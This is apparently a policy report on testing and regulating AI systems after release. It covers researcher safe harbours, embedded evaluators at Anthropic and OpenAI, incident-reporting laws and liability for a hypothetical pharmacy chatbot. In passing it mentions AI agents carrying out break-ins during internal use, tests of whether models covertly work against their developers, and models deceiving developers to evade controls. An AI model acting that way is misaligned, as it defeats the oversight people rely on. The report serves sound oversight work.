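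An open-weight model is easier to examine than a closed one. Anyone can run the same weights as many times as they want, study their internal activity, or repeat another team's test exactly several years later. A pharmacy assistant built on downloaded weights produces the same logs as any other, and its model changes only when the firm that built the assistant changes it. Companies that host open models can count requests, and researchers can test the altered versions that people share on sites such as Hugging Face.

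Nobody can measure how models are used on private computers, and people who want a model for fraud or hacking have good reason to run it there. Evidence of this misuse comes mostly from victims and police, after the harm.

### Testing without an invitation

A researcher without special access can question a company's AI pharmacy assistant as a customer would. She might show that it mishandles 30 of 1,000 questions about warfarin, but she can't tell how often customers ask about warfarin or whether the company changed the assistant overnight.

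An outside safety researcher may also be breaking a company's terms of service, which often forbid the attempts to get round safeguards that her work requires. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for that research.

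American law only partly protects researchers who test released AI systems. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main computer crime statute. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it isn't clear that testing a chatbot for bad medical advice counts as security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI researchers from the ban on breaking digital locks, largely because it thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their platforms rather than from the ban.

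A safe harbour could protect attackers who call themselves researchers. Safe harbours in software security address this by protecting researchers only if they leave other people's data alone, stop once they have proved the flaw exists, and tell the company before the public.

### The promises of September 2026

Outsiders invited by a company have had more access than the public, but rarely for long. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had agreed to five business days of testing GPT-6 Astra before its release but got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

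More time with a finished model would not have prevented that summer's break-ins, which happened during internal use. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place the model runs.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI. About a month later, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the access its own risk assessment teams have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's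 findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may object to these publicly without revealing the redacted content.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report and needs approval before it publishes. Anthropic has said it will consider widening these rights after the review.

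OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations:

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI approves which employees it may talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
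| Transluce (six weeks) | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Can't publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

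Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners, since nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right on the published terms. Apollo, for instance, can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it another way. The rule guards against gossip and misunderstanding, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether its employees' accounts are published. Apollo may still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

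Interviews are also less useful if employees are afraid to speak. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to speak.

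The embedded evaluators will do little to fill the gap after release. Anthropic does not give METR access to customer data, and OpenAI's first assessments focus on training and internal use. A pharmacy's customers would benefit only indirectly, if the evaluators found a fault in the underlying model. The software firm and the pharmacy would still be responsible for checking the assistant's real conversations.

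### What deep access has produced so far

METR published the most informative example on 5 November, after about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. The project began before the September promises. METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared the public version of Anthropic's August report with a private one. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

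But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He argued in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

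His second reason is serious, because publishing a faster way to build powerful models could add to the danger METR was assessing. Withholding such a method also serves the company's commercial interest, and readers can't tell which motive led to a particular cut. They do know that an outsider who saw the private evidence disagreed with the public report, which they would not have learned from Anthropic's report alone.

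### Who pays the evaluators?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements for evaluators, and rules out holding equity in the company or depending on it financially. Yet Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays directly for its work. The two companies have run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is large enough that Anthropic's fees are unlikely to make it dependent, but it still has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic satisfied.

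Nonprofits have weaker ties to the developers. METR is funded by donations and refuses payment for its assessments. In August it reported commitments of around $71 million over six months. It accepts free computing from AI companies, and has acknowledged that this and its access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing. Goodfire is closer to a contractor. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that the company turned the idea down.

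The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Each factory used to choose and pay its own pollution auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just under the legal limit when actual emissions were higher. Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment, published in 2013, in which they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

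Randomly assigning evaluators to the leading developers would be hard, because judging an AI system is much more difficult than measuring smoke and few organisations could do METR's work. Random assignment would suit ordinary products better. For example, an industry levy could pay for pharmacists to grade a sample of conversations from every AI assistant that answers questions about medicines, and no firm would choose its own graders.

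### Registering the auditors

California's AB 1405, a bill that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, would make auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out an AI audit required by state law. The agency would publish the auditors' details online and let the public report misconduct.

A register would help a pharmacy chain find out who is offering it an audit, and give an auditor's employees somewhere to complain. It would not show that an auditor is competent, because enrolment doesn't test that. The bill doesn't require anyone to commission an audit, so it would matter only where other laws require one.

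### Sharing reports of flaws

A researcher who finds that the model behind a pharmacy assistant confuses two similarly named drugs might tell the firm that makes the assistant, but a hospital whose chatbot runs on the same model would probably never hear about it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes that researchers report flaws on a standard form that gives the system's version, the steps to reproduce the fault and the likely harm. Companies would accept reports of any kind of flaw, not just security holes, and protect the people who send them. A coordination centre would pass each report to every developer, host and integrator it affects.

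Software and aviation already have such arrangements. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others about mistakes and near misses, and the aviation regulator limits the penalties for those who report unintentional violations. Sharing has also helped in at least one AI case, in which Anthropic found break-ins by its own agents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

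Publishing a flaw before it is fixed can help attackers, so a centre would have to warn the companies concerned first. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems assessors find before the assessors publish them. This is normal practice for security holes, but it is harder to defend when a fault is already misleading customers, who could protect themselves if they knew about it. The delay should be short and have a fixed end.

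### Privacy and trade secrets

Companies can reasonably limit access to protect their customers' privacy and their own secrets. An evaluator who reads pharmacy customers' conversations learns about their illnesses. An evaluator who studies a model's architecture may later work for a competitor, and Anthropic withholds this information from METR for that reason, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

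Some of the remedies are organisational. METR's team at Anthropic works separately from METR's other staff, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure on-site environment and cooling-off periods. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a few people with authority over the company will see material that the public can't.

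An evaluator also doesn't always need to see the data. She can write the grading rules, run them on the company's computers and take away only the totals, using the same privacy-preserving methods as any analysis of conversations. But she has to be sure that the company hasn't altered its records beforehand.

A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, can help an auditor check whether a software firm has altered or deleted its records of conversations. If anyone changes even one character of the file, the fingerprint no longer matches. Each night the firm could add random digits to every conversation, calculate its fingerprint and send the fingerprints to the auditor, who would learn nothing about the contents. Months later the auditor would pick 300 conversations at random, and the firm would have to produce the originals. If the firm had altered or deleted 1% of all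 the recorded conversations, the auditor would have about a 95% chance of detecting it. The firm could still cheat by never recording a conversation, so the auditor should compare the number of fingerprints with the laboratory's bill for that day's use.

Contracts can provide the remaining access to records along the supply chain. The software firm could add a reference number to the version details it stores with every conversation. Each company would keep its own records and agree in advance to hand over those with a given number after an injury. Adding the hospital's records would require the customer's consent. Investigators could then explain a bleed without pooling millions of private conversations.

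### Assessments that protect the company

A bad assessment can be worse than none if people rely on it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed system could miss the most important risks and protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of automated hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found published audits from 18. The law let employers decide whether their tools were covered, so outsiders couldn't tell whether an employer without a published audit was breaking the law or exempt from it.

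Embedded evaluation could fail in a similar way. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what assessors examine and sets different terms for each. A company could then advertise four independent assessors even though none had examined what later went wrong. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the deeper problem that the science does not yet support talk of "auditing". An accountant checks a company's books against settled rules, but nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, so an auditor's approval would rest on private judgement. Cotra would rather see the evidence published so that others can argue about it.

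Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial answer. It proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims made by the developer and publicly report whether the evidence supports them. Evidence could refute a claim such as "this model has not tried to evade our monitoring during internal use", whereas a general verdict of "safe" is almost impossible to refute. Specific claims also show readers what the evaluators did not examine. For the pharmacy assistant, the claim might be that it misses no more than 2 in 10,000 dangerous drug combinations. Pharmacists and patients could help decide which claims the firm has to make.

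The other safeguard is the right to describe restrictions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the deal with OpenAI. The rights have limits, since a company can tolerate a footnote about missing evidence more easily than the evidence itself. Transluce has gone further than most by promising to publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Its six weeks were due to start in early December, with a fuller assessment planned for 2027 on terms the two sides had yet to settle.

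## Which laws require evaluation after release?

Evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI by invitation, on terms the companies set. A law can take that choice away from the companies. Laws that apply after release impose two different duties. One is to report incidents, which means notifying an authority when the company learns of a serious harm. The other is to measure, which means checking how the system is performing even when nobody has complained.

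Reporting requirements are becoming common, but few of the laws compared here plainly require companies to keep measuring a product in use. Those that do are the European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems, European and British rules for medical devices, and a New York City law on hiring software. The EU's rules for high-risk AI won't apply to any product until December 2027.

### Who has to report, and how fast

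| Law | Who reports | Deadline | To whom | Maximum fine | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Companies that market high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread breach of EU law or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authority, or the EU's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
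| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | State of New York | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |

The AI Act puts most of its duties on "providers", the companies that put a system on the market under their own name. For a product like the pharmacy assistant, the provider would normally be the software firm. A serious incident is one that leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

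artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* requires a provider to report an incident as soon as it finds a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. The report is due within 15 days of the provider or the deployer becoming aware of the incident, though the provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. A firm that stores every version of its instructions can meet this rule easily, because it can restrict the live product and still keep the faulty version as evidence. The authority has seven days from the report to act.

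Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system as those instructions describe, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if they think it poses a risk. After a serious incident, they must tell the provider first and then the authorities. If a deployer can't reach the provider, the deployer takes on the provider's duty to report. The European Commission's draft guidance lets a deployer assume the provider can't be reached after 24 hours without an answer, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

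A reporting deadline can shorten only the time between finding a problem and reporting it. A 15-day limit would have brought OpenAI's report of the Medicare breach forward by about two weeks, but it would not have shortened the weeks before, when nobody at OpenAI knew about the breach.

### Europe's duty to measure

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime (European Commission, *Article 72*). The provider does this so that it can judge whether the system still meets the act's requirements, which include accuracy, resistance to attack and human oversight. Where relevant, it must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems. It must keep a written monitoring plan with the product's technical documents.

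Providers must also state their system's level of accuracy in its instructions (Article 15). If they have reason to think that the system no longer meets the requirements, they must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it (Article 20). Together, the scheme's rules come close to continuous evaluation, since they require a stated level of accuracy, repeated measurement and a response when the system falls short.

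Article 72 sets no sample size, no frequency and no maximum rate of harm. It requires only monitoring "proportionate" to the technology and its risks. A firm could propose to grade 500 conversations a month. If 20 in every 100,000 conversations contained a harmful answer, the firm would find one about every ten months and have no realistic chance of noticing if the rate doubled. It is unknown whether an authority would accept such a plan.

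The 2024 version of the act required the Commission to settle some of these details in a binding template by February 2026. An amending act of July 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026) removed that power, partly to let companies fit monitoring to their own organisation. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The first high-risk rules apply three months later, which leaves companies little time to build a monitoring system around the guidance.

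The list of high-risk uses includes software that screens job applicants, scores people's creditworthiness, marks exams or decides who gets public benefits. AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, can also be high-risk. Most chatbots fall into neither group, so Article 72 doesn't cover them, however many people use them.

### The dates, and the systems that escape them

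The amending act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before the high-risk rules were due to start. The act postponed those rules by 16 months for the listed uses, to 2 December 2027, and by a year for regulated products, to 2 August 2028.

Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter and still apply from 2 August 2026. But according to slides on the proposal released by the Council of the EU, no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Companies therefore have nothing to monitor or report under those articles yet.

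If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption extends to new copies of the same model, so a company that starts selling a credit-scoring tool in November 2027 could keep selling it for years without having to monitor it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

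The exemption for products released before the deadline is hard to reconcile with the reasons for checking products after release, since drift can make a credit-scoring tool less accurate without any change to its design. It also gives companies a reason to release products just before the deadline. But it lets companies that designed products under the old rules plan their costs, and it lets regulators start with fewer systems.

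Some deployers of high-risk systems, including public bodies, will also have to assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using it, and update the assessment if relevant facts change during use. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that this duty applies from 2 December 2027 and that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027.

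### The most capable models

Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose such risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and document the results. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, they must also assess and reduce risks that may come from the development, marketing "or the use" of the models. Since use continues after release, the duty to assess risks must continue too, but the article doesn't require developers to repeat any particular test.

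The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to monitor their models after release and to give suitable outside evaluators access for that purpose. They must send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, for example when a model has not changed. The code also gives the phrase "without undue delay" some content:

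- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are mandatory. Under Article 55, a developer that neither follows an approved code nor complies with a European standard must show the Commission that it meets its obligations in some other adequate way. Meta, which refused to sign, therefore has the same duties as signatories but must explain more about how it meets them. Following the code doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies, so it protects signatories less than a formal standard would.

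Like the American testing agreements, these rules do little for the pharmacy's customers, because they focus on systemic risk, which means large-scale harm such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping human control.

### California and New York

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its heaviest duties and all its fines fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the main requirements: published safety frameworks, transparency reports, assessments of catastrophic risk that companies share with the state, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models,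 a stage that most laws do not cover.

The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. It covers injuries or deaths that result from the theft of a model's weights or from loss of control over a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls counts only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and took place during a test of hacking ability, so lawyers could disagree about whether OpenAI had to report it to California.

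California's SB 53 does not require developers to evaluate a model after release. It requires each large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces risk, and it fines developers that don't follow their own frameworks. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required extensive testing before launch and continued testing afterwards, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

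This gives legal force to documents that used to be purely voluntary. But a developer can still weaken its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that promises weekly checks after release can break the law by skipping them, so it takes on more legal risk than one that promises none.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows California's law. It differs mainly in the 72-hour deadline, the higher fine for repeated violations and a new office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. Neither law requires an independent audit.

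New York City's 2021 law on hiring tools is narrower but stricter in one respect, because it bars employers from using a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects candidates of different sexes and ethnic groups or gives them high scores, ideally using data from real use. An employer that keeps using a tool therefore needs a new audit each year, but the law sets no limit on how large the differences may be.

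No federal statute imposes either duty on AI developers in general, and the order of June 2026 leaves testing voluntary. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but only Congress or the courts can override a state's statute. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. That probably makes Congress less likely to override the state laws without replacing them with federal duties.

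### Medical devices

Medical devices have the longest record of binding checks after sale, and the pharmacy assistant may well be a medical device. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software which uses a patient's own data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses can be a medical device. An assistant that tells a customer not to take ibuprofen because she takes warfarin does much the same thing. The software firm might try to avoid the rules by describing its product as general information, since the maker's stated purpose matters a lot in deciding whether a product counts as a medical device.

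Under the surveillance rules in the EU's 2017 regulation, manufacturers must report serious incidents within 15 days (ten for a death, two for a serious threat to public health) and regularly update a safety report on all but the lowest-risk devices. They must also tell the authorities if minor incidents become more frequent or more severe by a statistically significant margin, even if no single incident was serious. They must set the expected rate, the observation period and the statistical method in advance.

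Trend reporting is the closest requirement in these laws to the pharmacy's table of limits. How well it works depends on the amount of data. If the expected rate is 20 harmful answers per 100,000 and the firm grades only 100 conversations a day, it will need more than a year to detect a doubling. Until then, it can truthfully report no significant increase.

American rules tend to require reporting rather than evaluation. Device manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration within 30 days, or within five working days if they have to act quickly to prevent further serious harm. The agency can order surveillance of a particular device, but it has no general rule requiring makers of AI devices to measure how the devices perform in use. Until 1 December 2025 it accepted public comments on how to measure this, but Tobey and colleagues point out that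 it didn't ask about its own processes. They add that some makers of mental health chatbots are probably avoiding the agency by describing their products as wellness tools.

Since June 2025, manufacturers have had to plan and run surveillance of medical devices on sale in England, Wales and Scotland. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, writes that Britain, the EU and the US all moved more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real use in 2026, through conditional authorisation and duties to monitor. He thinks this could benefit patients and developers, but only if someone enforces the monitoring and pays for it.

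### Australia's plan

Australia does not yet have a law requiring evaluation after release. Its government has so far relied on existing regulators. *Keep Australians safe*, a page from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a new AI Safety Institute that will monitor and test AI systems and advise those regulators. The page does not mention any power for the institute to compel companies to act.

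On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a set of Australian Standards for AI. The government expects to bring the legislation to Parliament in early 2027, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The law firm Maddocks described the plan that week as a mandatory national framework for data centres and AI training. Its examples concern electricity rather than how a model treats its users: operators of large data centres would have to underwrite new power supply and cut their consumption when the grid needs it.

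The plan may have expanded since then. *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026) reports that the legislation would require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation of their models and quickly notify the government of incidents. This would be consistent with the government's anger over the Medicare breach, but the article cites no official document and misstates the scope of the EU's rules, so the claim needs to be checked against the bill. A parliamentary committee appointed on 20 August is also reviewing whether existing laws are adequate.

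### Enforcement so far

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model on the European market or withdraw it. By late November, the only steps it was known to have taken were requests for information. Uuk relays a report by the news site Rapporteur that the Commission had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

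In an open letter, three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. More importantly, they want the EU to be able to check developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Uuk's newsletter belongs to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict rules, but the complaint is sound because a regulator that can't repeat a test has to rely on the result the developer reports.

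The July 2026 amendments gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, stronger powers over products. It alone now supervises most systems, such as ChatGPT, whose maker also developed the underlying model. Its officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a company to give access to its AI system. A company that refuses can face a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. National authorities still supervise the pharmacy assistant, because the software firm built it on another company's model.

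In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied it and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The case illustrates a weakness of enforcing a company's own promises, which is that the company chooses how they are worded.

In December 2025 the New York State comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforces its law on hiring tools. City officials had looked at 32 employers and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff examined the same employers and found at least 17 potential cases.

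### Objections: cost, overlap and capacity

Objections about cost have already changed the law. The July 2026 act attributes the delay to late technical standards, some countries' slowness in setting up authorities, and the risk that keeping the original date would significantly raise companies' costs. The complaint was fair, because firms can't efficiently build monitoring systems to standards that haven't been written. Cost is a weaker argument against monitoring itself, because the law already scales the duty to the risk, lets smaller companies run simpler quality systems, and caps their fines at the lower of the two limits. For a small firm with a turnover of €5 million, the maximum fine would be €150,000.

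Companies also object to answering to several regulators for the same product. European lawmakers have accepted part of this objection. A maker of medical devices can add AI monitoring to its existing surveillance system, and under Article 73 it has to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because the device rules cover injuries. The July act moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime for similar reasons. In the United States, a developer must report incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, and the two states define incidents differently. A company with $500 million in revenue can easily afford to meet the shorter deadline everywhere, but the burden will grow if many more states write their own rules.

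Regulators' capacity is the harder problem. The July act provides for "adequate resources" for the AI Office, but these depend on the EU's ordinary budget negotiations, so very little is guaranteed. The act also lets the office appoint outside experts and auditors, call on national authorities for help, and recover the full cost of its work from companies that break the rules. But the office can recover costs only after proving a violation, and it needs staff to do that.

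Mills adds the problem that neither the EU nor Australia has specified which test methods would satisfy the law. The trend rule for medical devices offers one way around this without writing a test into statute. The manufacturer chooses the method but must commit to it before the results arrive.

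## Who in the supply chain answers for harm?

When a regulator fines a company for neglecting its monitoring, the money goes to the state. An injured customer must claim her hospital bills and lost wages from one of the companies in the supply chain. Which one owes her depends on the law, contracts she has never read and records she doesn't have.

Suppose the laboratory updates the model behind the pharmacy assistant on 1 March. On 4 March a customer tells the assistant that she takes warfarin and asks about ibuprofen for her knee. The old model would have warned her, but the new one replies that a few days of ibuprofen will be fine. She takes it, has a stomach bleed, spends a week in hospital and misses two months of work, at a cost of $40,000. She knows the pharmacy's name but has probably never heard of the software firm or the laboratory.

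### Three routes to compensation

In a negligence claim, the customer must prove that a company owed her a duty to take reasonable care, that it failed to do so, and that the failure caused her injury. American judges sometimes assess reasonable care with a comparison that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A company is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which

*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *L* is the size of the loss, and *P* is how much the precaution lowers the chance of that loss. Suppose the assistant gives ten harmful answers a day, and one in 500 leads to a bleed that costs $40,000. That makes about seven bleeds a year and a loss of $292,000. If automatically checking every drug pair would cost $60,000 a year and prevent half of the bleeds, a firm that doesn't do it is careless, because it saves $60,000 while its customers lose $146,000.

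Under strict product liability, a customer must show that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the company was careless. A company therefore doesn't pay for every accident, and an assistant that errs once in ten million conversations might not count as defective. In most American states a product can be defective in its manufacture, its design or its warnings. Someone who challenges the design usually has to show that a safer, practical alternative existed. In this case an obvious candidate for that alternative is the version of the assistant that ran until the end of February.

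The two routes can lead to different results for the same injury. A firm that grades 5,000 conversations a day needs about eight days to notice that harmful answers have doubled, so this customer, who asked her question on the third day, could hardly blame the firm for noticing too slowly. She might blame it for switching to an untested model. Under strict liability, neither point would matter if she could prove the defect.

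A contract claim depends on what a company promised. The customer has a contract with the pharmacy for the tablets and perhaps another under the website's terms of use. She normally has no contract with the software firm or the laboratory, so contracts matter mostly when the companies dispute among themselves who should pay.

| Company | To win in negligence, she shows that | To win in product liability, she shows that | Contract with her? |
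|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy chain | It offered the assistant without reasonable checks, or ignored warnings | It counts as the product's seller or maker, which varies by country and state | Probably |
| Software firm | It didn't test the new model, or left out an obvious safeguard | The assistant was defective | Rarely |
| Laboratory | It should have foreseen this kind of harm and guarded against it | The model was defective, or the laboratory helped build the assistant | Rarely |

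### The easiest company to find

The pharmacy can't expect to win by blaming the software. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but the customer's case against the pharmacy would be similar.

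The pharmacy has a better argument than Air Canada had. It bought a specialised product from a firm that claimed expertise, and it had no reason to doubt the answers three days after an unannounced update. The customer's case would be stronger if she found that pharmacists had reported odd advice and nobody had acted, or that the chain had never asked the software firm how it handled model updates.

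The outcome of a claim against the software firm could depend on its records. If the firm put the same 500 questions to the assistant every night and warfarin was among them, it should have seen the fault on 2 March. If it ran no such test, she can argue that a careful firm would have. A supplier may also face a claim unrelated to defects. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that a company selling AI hiring software had acted as the employers' "agent" and could itself be liable for discrimination, according to *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Dickinson Wright.

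Against any of the three, the customer has to prove that the advice caused the bleed. Warfarin causes some bleeds by itself. If ibuprofen multiplies the risk by *R*, then among people who take both and bleed, the share whose bleed is due to the ibuprofen is

(*R* − 1) / *R*

If *R* is 3, the share is two-thirds, which is enough for a court that applies a "more likely than not" standard. If *R* is 1.8, the share is 44%, and she would need other evidence, such as how soon the bleeding followed the tablets. The companies could also argue that she would have taken the ibuprofen whatever the assistant said. Many American courts presume that people heed an adequate warning, which helps her answer that argument.

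### The American rule on component makers

The laboratory is the hardest to hold liable, because it supplied only a component. American courts often follow a 1998 rule from the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under that rule, the maker of a component is liable if a defect in the component caused the harm. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the final product's design, and the integration made that product defective.

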